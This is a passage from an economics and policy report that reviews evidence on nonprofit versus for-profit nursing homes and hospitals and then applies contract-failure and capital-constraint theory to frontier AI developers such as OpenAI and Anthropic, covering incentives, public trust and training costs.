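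Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that nursing homes under private equity took in patients with lower health risks. Yet mortality was 11% higher after they used an instrumental variable to correct for which patients went where. Staffing and compliance with care standards fell. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, compared each home before and after its purchase and estimated a 10% increase in mortality, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, the data covered more than 7 million patients, and the count included deaths up to 90 days after discharge.

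According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, the earlier version also found that going to a private-equity home made a patient 50% more likely to take antipsychotic drugs, which doctors are advised to avoid giving the elderly. This resembles Weisbrod's finding on sedatives. The group also reports that after a buyout a home's lease payments rose by 75% and its interest payments by about 325%. Some of the harm may therefore come from debt and rent rather than from the new owner's greater interest in profit.

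Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, compared 302 homes that private-equity firms had bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes. After a buyout, long-stay residents made more emergency visits, and more of them were hospitalized for conditions that good routine care can often control. Neither buyout study shows how a nonprofit would have done. But the theory is about how much the people in charge gain from cutting costs, and these studies suggest that the size of that gain can matter a great deal to patients, even among for-profit owners.

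### Hospitals

Evidence from hospitals is less favourable to nonprofits. In the 1990s, California began paying hospitals much more to treat poor patients. Because the change applied to every type of hospital, the economist Mark Duggan could compare how each type responded, which is more informative than comparing their usual behaviour. He found that nonprofit hospitals pursued the newly profitable patients just as eagerly as for-profit ones did, and that they saved the extra money instead of spending it on better care. The nondistribution constraint kept the money inside the nonprofits, as the law intends, but did not make them spend it on patients.

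On average, though, nonprofit hospitals score better on quality. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) covers 3,209 nonprofit and 1,082 for-profit American hospitals between 2001 and 2018. Its quality index, built for the later years, combines death rates, readmissions and the share of patients who would not recommend the hospital, with zero as roughly the average. Nonprofits scored 0.08 and for-profits −0.29. Nonprofits also had somewhat more patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, at 18.9% of admissions against 16.5%. Charity care made up almost the same share of expenses, 1.7% at nonprofits and 1.8% at for-profits. These are plain averages, so the differences may partly reflect where the hospitals are and who founded them.

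The paper is mainly about how to ensure that a nonprofit's managers do their jobs well. The large nonprofit hospital groups in its sample had 19.8 directors on average, while the for-profit groups had 9. The median outside director of a for-profit group earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 in its shares. Nonprofit directors were usually unpaid, and fewer of them had worked in health care. Nonprofit chief executives earned more when their hospitals made more money, but their pay did not vary with the quality of care or the amount of charity the hospitals provided.

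Takeovers are another way to remove poor managers. A nonprofit hospital has no shares to buy, but its board can hand control to a hospital group. After such a deal, the yearly chance that the chief executive leaves rises by nearly 10 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. But these deals are rarer for nonprofits. Hospital groups acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was about 2 percentage points lower. The difference was larger among hospitals losing money. Poor care did not make a nonprofit more likely to be taken over.

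State supervision explains more than half of the difference in takeover rates. In many states an attorney general, a court or a health department must approve the acquisition of a nonprofit hospital. The difference was 1.1 percentage points in states with no such rule and 3.7 points in states that required one approval. It remained when the researchers compared hospitals in the same regional market on either side of a state border. Financially weak nonprofits were also more likely to close in the stricter states, perhaps because the rules deterred potential rescuers. Overall, nonprofits closed less often than for-profit hospitals, 0.9% of which closed each year.

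Lewellen and colleagues note that weak incentives may be worth having if strong ones would distort care. Their results still weaken the case that legal form produces good service. A nonprofit hospital's chief executive would benefit less than an owner from cutting quality, but would also suffer little if quality slipped.

### Whether customers know the difference

Nonprofit status can let a founder charge more only if customers know which producers are nonprofit. Malani and David (2008), in *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, checked whether more than 2,800 hospitals, nursing homes and child-care providers told customers if they were nonprofit.

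Researchers looked at the websites of nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes across the United States, and at telephone directories in ten cities. For comparison, they counted how often religious providers mentioned their religion.

| | Mention nonprofit status in the directory | Religious providers that mention religion in the directory | Mention nonprofit status on the home page | Religious providers that mention religion on the home page |
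|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 2.5% | 100% | 18% | 70% |
| Nursing homes | 7.2% | 26% | 26% | 62% |
| Nonprofit child care | 2.8% | 56% | Not studied | Not studied |

More than 35% of the hospitals and nursing homes with websites did not mention their nonprofit status anywhere on the site. Cost can hardly be the reason, since a five-line directory advertisement in Boston cost $130 a month in 2006 and one more word would have added little. Child-care providers also found room for other credentials, with 33 of the 43 accredited providers mentioning their accreditation. Malani and David interviewed three hospital marketing directors. All three said they would include nonprofit status because customers like it, but none knew whether their current advertisements mentioned it.

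Religion is an imperfect comparison because almost every religious hospital is a nonprofit, so patients may infer from a saint's name that a hospital is both. If that explained why nonprofit hospitals rarely mention their status, those with no religious or academic connection should mention it more often, but they did not.

The silence about nonprofit status is evidence against the idea that nonprofits attract customers by advertising their form. It is much weaker evidence about how they behave, because a manager who cannot take the profits has less reason to skimp whether or not patients know the hospital is nonprofit. Doctors may also know which hospitals are nonprofit and advise patients accordingly, and some patients may take the label as a sign of inefficiency, which would give hospitals a reason not to advertise it. The study also doesn't cover donors, who have a tax reason to find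 out whether a hospital is nonprofit.

Other research suggests that many customers don't know whether a provider is nonprofit. Malani and David cite a 1993 survey in which only 56% of parents with children at nonprofit day-care centres knew that the centre was nonprofit, and 14% called it an important reason for their choice. If that is typical, nonprofits must exist more because of tax breaks, donations or founders who care about the work than because they can charge higher prices.

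Malani, Philipson and David reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found that very few studies measured anything that could distinguish the rival theories. If forced to choose, they would attribute nonprofits' distinctive behaviour to their founders' altruism. On that view, a founder's choice of nonprofit form is evidence of altruism, but forcing the form on a reluctant founder would achieve little. Hospitals that change form provide a better test of whether the form itself matters, and Lewellen and colleagues report lower quality after nonprofit hospitals become for-profit.

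### When the form seems to matter

Nonprofit nursing homes have the clearest advantage with residents who have nobody to check on them. Malani and David describe a 2002 study by the economist Shin-Yi Chou that looked separately at residents with and without family to watch over them. Nonprofits gave better care than for-profit homes to residents without family, but not to the rest. This closely matches what Hansmann's theory predicts. However, residents without family did not seek out nonprofit homes, and Chou did not control for price.

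*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of 10,168 homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10% less, so some families may have knowingly chosen cheaper, lower-quality care.

Better information seems to reduce the value of nonprofit status. Jones, Propper and Smith (2017), in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, studied American nursing homes after consumers suddenly got more information about them. The share of nonprofit homes fell as some closed and others became for-profit, and the lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to do either. Nonprofit status had apparently protected some low-quality homes. This fits Vlassopoulos's argument that the nonprofit form is useful mainly where reputation does not work.

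A nursing home's quality also depends on its competitors. Ronald and colleagues report that some nonprofits in mostly for-profit areas behave more like businesses and let quality slip as they chase revenue. For-profit homes are generally better where public and nonprofit homes dominate. Comparing homes within one such area can therefore miss much of the benefit of having nonprofits there, because their rivals have improved too.

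### From nursing homes to AI developers

Nursing homes are local businesses with frail customers, and governments pay most of the bills. Many buyers of AI models are companies that can test a model before committing to it and switch suppliers later, so they have less need for the assurance that nonprofit form gives. But buyers cannot easily see how carefully a developer tested a model for dangerous behaviour, or what it decided to leave out when a release was late. In those respects, they are more like Chou's residents without family.

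The financial stakes are also much higher in AI, where the founders of a leading developer could give up billions of dollars, while the managers of a nonprofit nursing home give up a modest profit. Removing such a large temptation might change behaviour more than it does in nursing homes. But people would also have a much stronger reason to get round the rule or abandon the nonprofit form, and nursing homes offer little evidence on how well the rule holds under that pressure.

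An 11% advantage in staffing, averaged over studies that disagree widely, is useful to a government that pays for thousands of homes. It is less useful for judging the handful of leading AI developers, because an average is a poor guide to any one organisation.

The findings on hospital governance probably apply better to AI developers, because they depend more on nonprofit law and the absence of shareholders than on medicine. An American AI charity would normally have the same kind of board as a nonprofit hospital and the same main supervisor, the state attorney general. Lewellen and colleagues cite a 2004 count in which more than half of the states had fewer than four staff to oversee all their nonprofits. OpenAI's long talks with two attorneys general show that a very large charity can get much more attention, at least during a reorganisation.

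Donor oversight may make AI charities behave better than the hospitals. Donations make up only about 1% of the hospitals' revenue, and Lewellen and colleagues warn that nonprofits with more generous donors may work differently. Ai2 gets most of its money from a single foundation, which can monitor the laboratory closely and stop funding it if unhappy with its work.

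## Who has to trust an AI developer, and what nonprofit form assures them of

People outside an AI developer cannot check how carefully it tests its models, how well it guards them against theft, what it does with other people's data, or whether it publishes its worst test results. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven safeguards that a society might want from the most advanced developers, such as watching for illicit requests and letting governments test a model before its release. Ball notes that only the developer can take primary responsibility for these safeguards.

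Customers, donors, employees, governments and bystanders rely on this hidden work, but not all of them pay the developer. That matters because, in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a selfish founder gives up profit only if doing so reassures people who will then pay more.

### Customers

An AI developer can quietly answer questions with a smaller model than the one it sold. Ball points out that developers already adjust their models almost every week, so customers could easily miss the switch. A bank that runs its own tests would probably catch it, but an ordinary subscriber might only feel that the answers had got worse.

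Testing is much less useful for checking how a developer handles data. A law firm that uploads its clients' papers can rarely tell from the model's answers whether the developer kept or trained on them. Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who supported a pause in AI development what they most wanted addressed during it. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, just ahead of AI safety with 20%.

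Customers pay for the service, so a developer they trusted could charge them more, as the theory requires. But they have other protections. Contracts and privacy law can forbid particular uses of data, auditors can inspect a developer's systems, and a developer caught misusing one client's files would lose other clients. The nonprofit form adds the most protection where nobody is likely to discover the misuse.

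OpenAI's hybrid structure probably adds little assurance even there. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's charitable mission used to take priority over profit in general, but since October 2025 it has done so only in decisions about safety and security. A decision to train on customers' conversations would most likely count as ordinary business.

### Donors

A donor who pays for safety research faces the same problem as Ellman's alumna, because the developer may move an equal sum of its own money from safety to making models more capable. The donor may not be able to tell from the research results whether this happened, because some research serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

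Donors pay directly for the assurance that nonprofit form gives, but they can also protect themselves by giving in instalments, taking a seat on the board, or paying an independent laboratory to test other people's models. Donors who have promised money but not yet paid it keep some influence, because they can withhold it. When OpenAI (2015) announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

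### Employees

Glaeser and Shleifer apply their argument to staff as well. A professor in a town with one university may have skills that are worth less elsewhere, so the university could hold down the professor's pay. A nonprofit gains less by doing so than a for-profit employer would. Glaeser and Shleifer add that competition between employers can solve the problem without nonprofits, as in Silicon Valley. Leading AI researchers have this protection, since several rich companies would be glad to hire them.

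Researchers cannot control how others will use their work. Someone who spends five years making a model more powerful has to trust that the people in charge will still be careful with it later, and an ordinary employment contract includes no such promise. A researcher who wants that assurance can accept a lower salary or go without shares in exchange for it.

OpenAI's early history suggests that the assurance had some value. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) credits OpenAI's nonprofit focus with helping it hire top researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, but does not show that they would have refused to join a for-profit company.

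In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's restructuring. The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reported their claim that executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of nonprofit control, and that it had helped with recruitment. In a passage quoted by Firstpost, they argued that ending this control would breach the trust of employees and donors who had relied on it. Fortune (2025) quoted a harsher charge from the filing, that OpenAI had used its mission as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was staying and its mission would not change. The court declined to accept the brief, partly because it consisted of factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions. The brief shows that some recruits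 had taken the nonprofit form seriously, though twelve opponents of the restructuring are not a fair sample of the staff.

Employees can also see the safety work from the inside, which makes them better monitors than any other patron. Being paid in shares may make them worse monitors, because they then gain from a higher valuation, as investors do. Feldman and colleagues recount that when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Loyalty may explain this as well as money does.

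### Governments

Governments buy AI services, pay for research and answer to voters for public safety. They need to know whether a developer has shown them its most capable model, and whether foreign spies could steal it. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that governments that are bad at monitoring contracts will tend to deal with nonprofits.

Governments seem to struggle with AI companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply antitrust and intellectual property law to technology firms. It also reports that in 2021 the United States allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

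But a government, unlike other patrons, can make testing a condition of sale, send inspectors and impose fines. A government too weak to do these things well would probably also struggle to enforce the nondistribution constraint, which depends on officials noticing when insiders take too much. So nonprofit form is a poor substitute for a capable regulator, though it may be a useful addition to one.

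### People who buy nothing

Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients who never bought anything from the developer or donated to it are not patrons in Hansmann's sense, but they depended on its security as much as any customer did. They also had no way to pay for better security.

Extending the earlier numerical example shows why this is a serious problem for the theory. Glaeser and Shleifer did not publish this application of their model. As before, K(E) = 2√E, d = 0.8 and m = 2, but now the whole loss, mE, falls on outsiders.

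Buyers lose nothing, so they take nothing off the price. The founder's effort stays the same, because the founder ignored the loss after the sale anyway. It is 1 in a company and 0.64 in a nonprofit. The for-profit founder therefore gains

S + 2 − 1 = S + 1,

and the nonprofit founder gains

0.8(S + 1.6) − 0.64 = 0.8S + 0.64.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cost-cutting effort | 1 | 0.64 |
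| Harm to outsiders | 2 | 1.28 |
| Amount buyers take off the price | 0 | 0 |
| Founder's gain, if S = 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Founder's gain, if S = 10 | 11 | 8.64 |

The for-profit founder is better off than the nonprofit founder by 0.2S + 0.36, which is positive however small the surplus S is. Nobody now pays more for a nonprofit's restraint, so a selfish founder never chooses the nonprofit form, although that form would still cut harmful effort from 1 to 0.64.

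Many accidents would also hurt some customers. If S were 2, the founder would choose nonprofit form only if customers bore at least 78% of the harm. Their share would be far smaller for a stolen model or a disease designed with AI.

Liability addresses the problem more directly. If a company's founder expects to pay a share r of the harm, cost-cutting stops where K′(E) = 1 + rm. When r is 1, cost-cutting effort falls to about 0.11, the level a founder would choose if they counted the harm as their own. When r is one-eighth, effort falls to 0.64, the same level as under nonprofit form. Effort would fall to about 0.44 in a nonprofit that faced this same one-eighth liability, so liability can add to the effect of nonprofit form.

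A developer that is held liable cannot pay out more than it owns. A catastrophe could cost many times that, so the developer could expect to pay only a small share of the damage from the largest harms. Victims may also be unable to prove which model was involved.

Audits are another possibility. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised by government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Because these developers would face less liability, outsiders would be safer only if the audits were good.

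Nonprofit form may suit organizations that audit AI developers better than it suits the developers themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that diamond buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, which is a nonprofit, presumably in part to show that sellers can't easily corrupt it. An auditor's findings are useful only if people trust them, and its founders would give up far less profit by choosing nonprofit form than the founders of a leading AI developer would.

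### What could still support the form

The same difficulty arises with other numbers, and even when the founder is unselfish. Founders could be as careful in a company as in a nonprofit, and in a company they could keep the surplus as cash and give it away if they wished. As long as nobody pays extra for the nonprofit's promise, founders who trust themselves gain nothing by restricting themselves. Much of the possible harm at the frontier falls on outsiders, so support for the nonprofit form there has to come from altruism, donors, recruits or law.

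Altruistic founders may have reason to choose the nonprofit form because they will not stay in charge forever. Founders who trust themselves now may not trust their successors, or may doubt their own judgement after ten years of temptation. They might accept a lower income to bind whoever runs the laboratory later. This is a good reason to choose the form, but it requires founders who care about strangers and are modest about themselves.

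Donors can pay on the outsiders' behalf. In the example, a gift of G would persuade a selfish founder to choose nonprofit form if

0.8(S + G + 1.6) − 0.64 ≥ S + 1,

which means that G has to be at least 0.25S + 0.45. That is 0.95 when S is 2, and 2.95 when S is 10. The form prevents only 0.72 of harm in either case, so even donors who valued the outsiders' safety as highly as the outsiders did would not give enough.

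Donors might pay for the nonprofit form if each unit of effort did ten times as much harm. The form would then prevent harm of 7.2, so a gift of 2.95 would be good value. But the added safety would protect everyone, including people who gave nothing, so each donor would prefer that somebody else paid.

Researchers who accept lower pay from a nonprofit help it in the same way donors do, since a dollar saved on salaries adds as much to its surplus as a dollar given. But the more profit a company could share with them, the more pay they give up by working for the nonprofit.

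A law could require developers to be nonprofits. In the example, this would reduce a reluctant founder's effort to 0.64 without anyone having to pay for it. But with S at 10, the founder would lose 2.36, more than three times the harm prevented, and would have a strong incentive to move abroad or get around the rule. A legislature strong enough to impose the nonprofit form could probably achieve more with liability and inspections.

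### What OpenAI's founders promised

OpenAI's announcement in December 2015 suggests that it chose nonprofit form to reassure donors and recruits. It had nothing to sell at the time, so the choice was not a way to charge customers more. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the announcement that the research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that this would make it easier to focus on doing good. As a nonprofit, they said, OpenAI aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to "the best in the field", and ended with a list of nine donors.

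OpenAI's founders were using the nonprofit form as Glaeser and Shleifer would expect, to signal their motives. But their promises went well beyond what the nondistribution constraint requires. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. A nonprofit can abandon all of these policies without distributing any profits to insiders, so the constraint doesn't prevent it from doing so.

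The wording was easy to change. In *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) originally called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The page now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that a 2024 revision cut the mission statement to a single sentence that no longer mentioned safety or freedom from the need for financial return. These edits do not prove that anyone's conduct changed, but a researcher who had joined because of the original words would have had little power to keep them.

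### Motives other than money

Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest, and that they hoped OpenAI would become one. Leading the field was therefore part of the plan from the beginning. The nondistribution constraint does not restrain the desire to lead, the desire for prestige or power, or a scientist's desire to see whether something will work.

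Suppose, in the model, that skipping safety tests saves money and also gets an AI model out sooner, and that each unit of effort E is worth an extra p to the founder because of the earlier release. A for-profit founder then raises E until K′(E) + p = 1, and a nonprofit founder until dK′(E) + p = 1. If p is 0.5, the for-profit founder's effort is 4 and the nonprofit founder's is 2.56.

An ambitious nonprofit founder therefore does more than twice as much harmful cost-cutting as a company founder who cares only about money, whose effort was 1. Outsiders who judged the two by legal form would trust the nonprofit founder, who does more of the harmful cost-cutting.

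The same numbers also support the best defense of nonprofits. When the two founders are equally ambitious, the nonprofit founder does 36% less harm than the company founder. Taking away much of the personal gain from profit removes one strong pressure, though others remain. A nonprofit also has no shareholders to press for an earlier release, and no employees whose shares would rise in value from one.

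This reply assumes that ambitious founders value a nonprofit's surplus less than cash, which is doubtful in AI. While a hospital director can spend a surplus on a grander office, the head of an AI laboratory can spend it on another training run, and may want that more than a private fortune. For a founder who would put every dollar of profit into computing power anyway, d is close to 1, so legal form makes almost no difference to effort, which in this example would be about 4 under either form.

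Founders who sincerely care about safety can end up taking more risks if they believe their own laboratory is the most careful. They may think that any delay helps less careful rivals, and that cutting a test short is therefore the responsible choice. Removing the profit motive does not prevent this reasoning, since people running a charity can follow it as easily as people running a company. Nonprofit form is more reassuring when the people in charge do not think that everything depends on their being first.

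### Whether the public trusts nonprofit developers more

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared public trust in AI developers by legal form. The closest evidence is a much older survey, in which the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) asked Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. About 40% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in a nonprofit research organisation (OpenAI was the example), compared with 44% for technology companies and 50% for university researchers.

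The nonprofit scored lower because fewer people were familiar with it. Twenty-three percent had no opinion of it, compared with 12% for technology companies. In both cases, about half of those with an opinion had confidence. Roughly 660 people answered each question, so small differences mean little, but a strong preference for nonprofits should have shown up.

Newer studies of trust in AI do not measure the effect of nonprofit form. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The options included private firms, the US government and two kinds of partnership, but not a nonprofit. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, but treated them as one group. Morning Consult's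 *The AI Trust Report* (2026) tracks trust in individual brands.

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the characteristics of imaginary companies. Trust depended most on transparency and benevolence, which included asking for public feedback and acting on it. The experiment did not vary legal form, so it did not test whether nonprofit form earns trust.

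Americans trust nonprofits more than large businesses. In Independent Sector's *Trust in Nonprofits and Philanthropy* (2026), a survey of 3,000 adults, 56% had high trust in nonprofits to do what is right, and 19% had high trust in large businesses to do so. The figures for avoiding conflicts of interest were closer, at 43% and 29%. This trust might not extend to a nonprofit AI laboratory. When asked about a nonprofit that used generative AI in many of its operations, 37% said this would make them less likely to trust it, and 22% said more likely.

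In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans conducted in late 2025 and published by Anthropic (2026), only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that people trusted university and nonprofit researchers, among other sources, for guidance on AI safety. But people who trust nonprofit researchers' advice may not trust a nonprofit to build AI.

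Anthropic's mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, does not seem to have won the company much public confidence. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 30% of adults trusted the US government more to judge the safety of AI models and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Verasight asked this during a public dispute between the government and the company, and the question did not mention the Trust, which many respondents had probably never heard of.

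People were much clearer about wanting outside checks. Verasight found that 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices. A developer that wanted the public's trust would probably gain more by letting outsiders check its work than by giving up profit, though nobody has tested this comparison.

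## Why nonprofits run short of capital, and how large the gap is at the frontier

A nonprofit can pay for growth with gifts, surplus kept from earlier years, or loans. It cannot sell shares, because a shareholder would have a claim on the surplus. The resulting limit on growth is called the capital constraint. Hansmann gave the fullest account of it in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (Hansmann, 1981), a year after he named the nondistribution constraint.

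### Gifts, loans and surplus

Gifts are an unreliable source of capital because each potential donor is tempted to let others pay. Nonprofits funded mainly by sales receive few gifts.

Loans can bring in more, but lenders will not pay for everything. Suppose a laboratory borrows the full $100 million price of a set of chips and then fails. If the chips sell second-hand for $70 million, the lender loses $30 million. If the laboratory had put in $40 million of its own and borrowed $60 million, the lender would have got all its money back. Lenders to any business want the borrower to put in some of its own money for this reason. A company can raise that money by selling shares, but a nonprofit has to find it from gifts or surplus. Lenders also seem more cautious with nonprofits than with companies, according to Hansmann.

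In principle a lender could accept a thinner cushion and charge more interest. But higher interest makes the laboratory more likely to miss a payment, and the lender then has to seize the chips or negotiate new terms, both of which are expensive. The lender would also want a say in how the laboratory is run, which it could get only by threatening to call in the loan or refuse the next one. Shares developed to deal with these problems. A loan could imitate shares, with payments that rise and fall with results and some power over decisions, but Hansmann points out that the borrower might then no longer count as a nonprofit.

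A dollar of surplus therefore pays for equipment and adds to the cushion that lets the nonprofit borrow more. Surplus tends to arrive when it is needed, since an organisation with more customers than it can serve can raise its prices. Hansmann still expected surplus to fall short wherever demand was growing quickly.

The history of two industries fits this account. In 1975, nonprofits ran a smaller share of private nursing homes in the American states where the elderly population had risen fastest. During the 1960s, for-profit hospitals gained the most ground on nonprofit ones in states with fast-growing populations. Hansmann thought limited access to capital was the most natural explanation, but he allowed that managers who cannot keep the profits may also have less reason to expand. A large gift would solve a shortage of capital, but it would not give those managers more reason to expand.

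### How fast a nonprofit can grow

A standard formula from corporate finance gives the speed at which an organisation can grow without selling shares. Let E be its own funds and D its debt, so that its assets are worth D + E. Let r be the yearly return on those assets before interest, and i the interest rate. The organisation earns r(D + E) and pays iD to its lenders, which leaves a surplus of

r(D + E) − iD = rE + D(r − i).

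If it keeps the whole surplus, its own funds grow each year by that amount divided by E:

g = r + (D/E)(r − i).

As long as lenders allow the same ratio of debt to own funds, a nonprofit's borrowing can grow as fast as those funds, and so can the whole organisation.

Borrowing speeds growth only if the assets earn more than the interest rate. If they earn less, each borrowed dollar shrinks the organisation's own funds. This is a serious problem for an AI laboratory, which must pay for chips and staff for months before a new model earns anything.

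Suppose the assets usually earn 20% and the interest rate is 8%. The last column below gives the single-year return at which the organisation would lose all its own funds, leaving its lenders with no cushion.

| Debt for each dollar of own funds | Yearly growth | Return that wipes out own funds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −100% |
| $1 | 32% | −46% |
| $3 | 56% | −19% |
| $19.17 | 250% | +2.6% |

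The bottom row shows how much debt a laboratory would need to grow 3.5-fold in a year. The cost of training frontier models is rising at that rate, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026. A single year in which its assets earned 2.6% instead of 20% would ruin a laboratory with this much debt, so no sensible lender would provide it.

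A laboratory with no debt would have to earn a surplus of $2.50 a year for every dollar it owned to keep up with the same growth in costs.

### Where nonprofits can still win

Nonprofits have one financial advantage in that they do not have to earn a return for investors. In the model in the appendix to Hansmann's article, a nonprofit starts with some donated capital, pays nothing for it and reinvests every surplus. It can therefore survive at a price that would put a for-profit company out of business.

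The model implies that a nonprofit can compete as long as it is less efficient than a company by a smaller percentage than the share of the company's costs that goes to investors' returns, including the tax on them. If that share is 30%, a nonprofit that gets 75% as much output as a company from the same staff and equipment can survive, but one that gets 65% as much cannot.

If demand is steady, such a nonprofit keeps saving and expanding, prices fall, and companies gradually leave the industry. But if demand grows faster than nonprofits can save, companies raise money from investors and serve the customers that nonprofits lack the capacity to serve. Demand for AI is growing very quickly. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

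The appendix also assumes that capital never wears out. AI chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI's figures show performance per dollar rising about 49% a year, so new chips do the same work as last year's for about two-thirds of the price. A nonprofit has to replace its old chips just as a company does, so not having to pay investors saves it less than it would save an organisation whose main asset was a building.

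### Whether tax exemption makes up for the shortage

Hansmann considered the capital constraint the best available reason for exempting nonprofits from income tax. Corporate tax took about half of profits when he wrote, so taxing nonprofits would have roughly halved the surplus they could reinvest. In his model, a nonprofit that has stopped growing has no surplus to tax, so the exemption helps only those still growing.

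Hansmann did not think a shortage of capital alone justified a subsidy. If that shortage were the only difference between nonprofits and companies, the subsidy would be wasted, because companies could provide the service instead. It makes sense only where contract failure means that nonprofits serve customers better. The subsidy is also poorly targeted, since it gives the most to the nonprofits with the largest surpluses. He believed that many nonprofit hospitals already had too much capital, while nonprofit nursing homes had too little.

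Shaviro (1997), the law professor who raised the puzzle of the missing nonprofit garages, objected in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* that the nonprofit form also keeps capital from leaving. If John and Catherine MacArthur had left their fortune to the car industry, it would have moved elsewhere once making cars became less profitable. Because they left it to a foundation, it will stay in the charitable sector indefinitely. Shaviro therefore saw no general reason to think that nonprofits have too little capital rather than too much. He added that difficulty raising money is simply one of the disadvantages of choosing the form, and that a disadvantage does not entitle anyone to compensation.

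The objection about trapped money is strong for charity as a whole but weak for a new AI laboratory, which has no old endowment to draw on. The other objection fully applies to laboratories. A founder who chooses the nonprofit form gives up shares to gain trust, and the public should help pay for that trade only if it gets something in return.

In *The Nonprofit Sector's Capital Constraint*, Goodspeed and Kenyon (1993) questioned whether a lack of capital limits nonprofits at all. They argued that even if it does, tax exemption is only a second-best way to increase nonprofits' output, much like subsidising an industry that produces public goods. The Tax Foundation (2024), an American research group, favours taxing all nonprofit income except donations, so that nonprofits' businesses compete with companies on equal terms.

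The tax exemption could not do much for a frontier developer in any case. The federal tax rate on company profits is now 21%, which would reduce a 20% annual return to 15.8%. At those rates, a laboratory that started with $1 billion and reinvested all its profits would have about $2.1 billion after five years if it paid the tax and about $2.5 billion if it did not. Frontier developers now spend the $400 million difference on compute in a few days.

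### What a training run costs

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive of the runs with cost estimates by July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

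These estimates include only the part of the chips' working life that the run used up. If chips last four years and a run occupies them for three months, the estimate includes a sixteenth of their price. A run that used up $400 million of its chips' value would therefore have needed $6.4 billion worth of chips. Someone has to buy and house all of them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one data centre that Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. A developer that rents instead has to commit to renting for years.

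*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For the models it studied in detail, chips and staff were the biggest expenses, and energy was only 2% to 6% of the total. Epoch AI's newer estimate of cost growth is higher, at 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its estimates that the compute in frontier training runs is growing fivefold a year and that chips are improving 1.49-fold a year, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

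A tenfold rise since GPT-4, however, works out to only about twofold a year. This may be partly because Poleg's chart can include only models with published estimates, so the most expensive recent ones may be missing. The 3.5-fold rate is the best current figure, but it would be unwise to rely on a conclusion that doesn't hold if the rate is 2.4-fold.

A final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on compute. The developer pays for experiments and failed attempts beforehand, and for chips to answer customers' questions afterwards. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

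### What Anthropic has raised and promised

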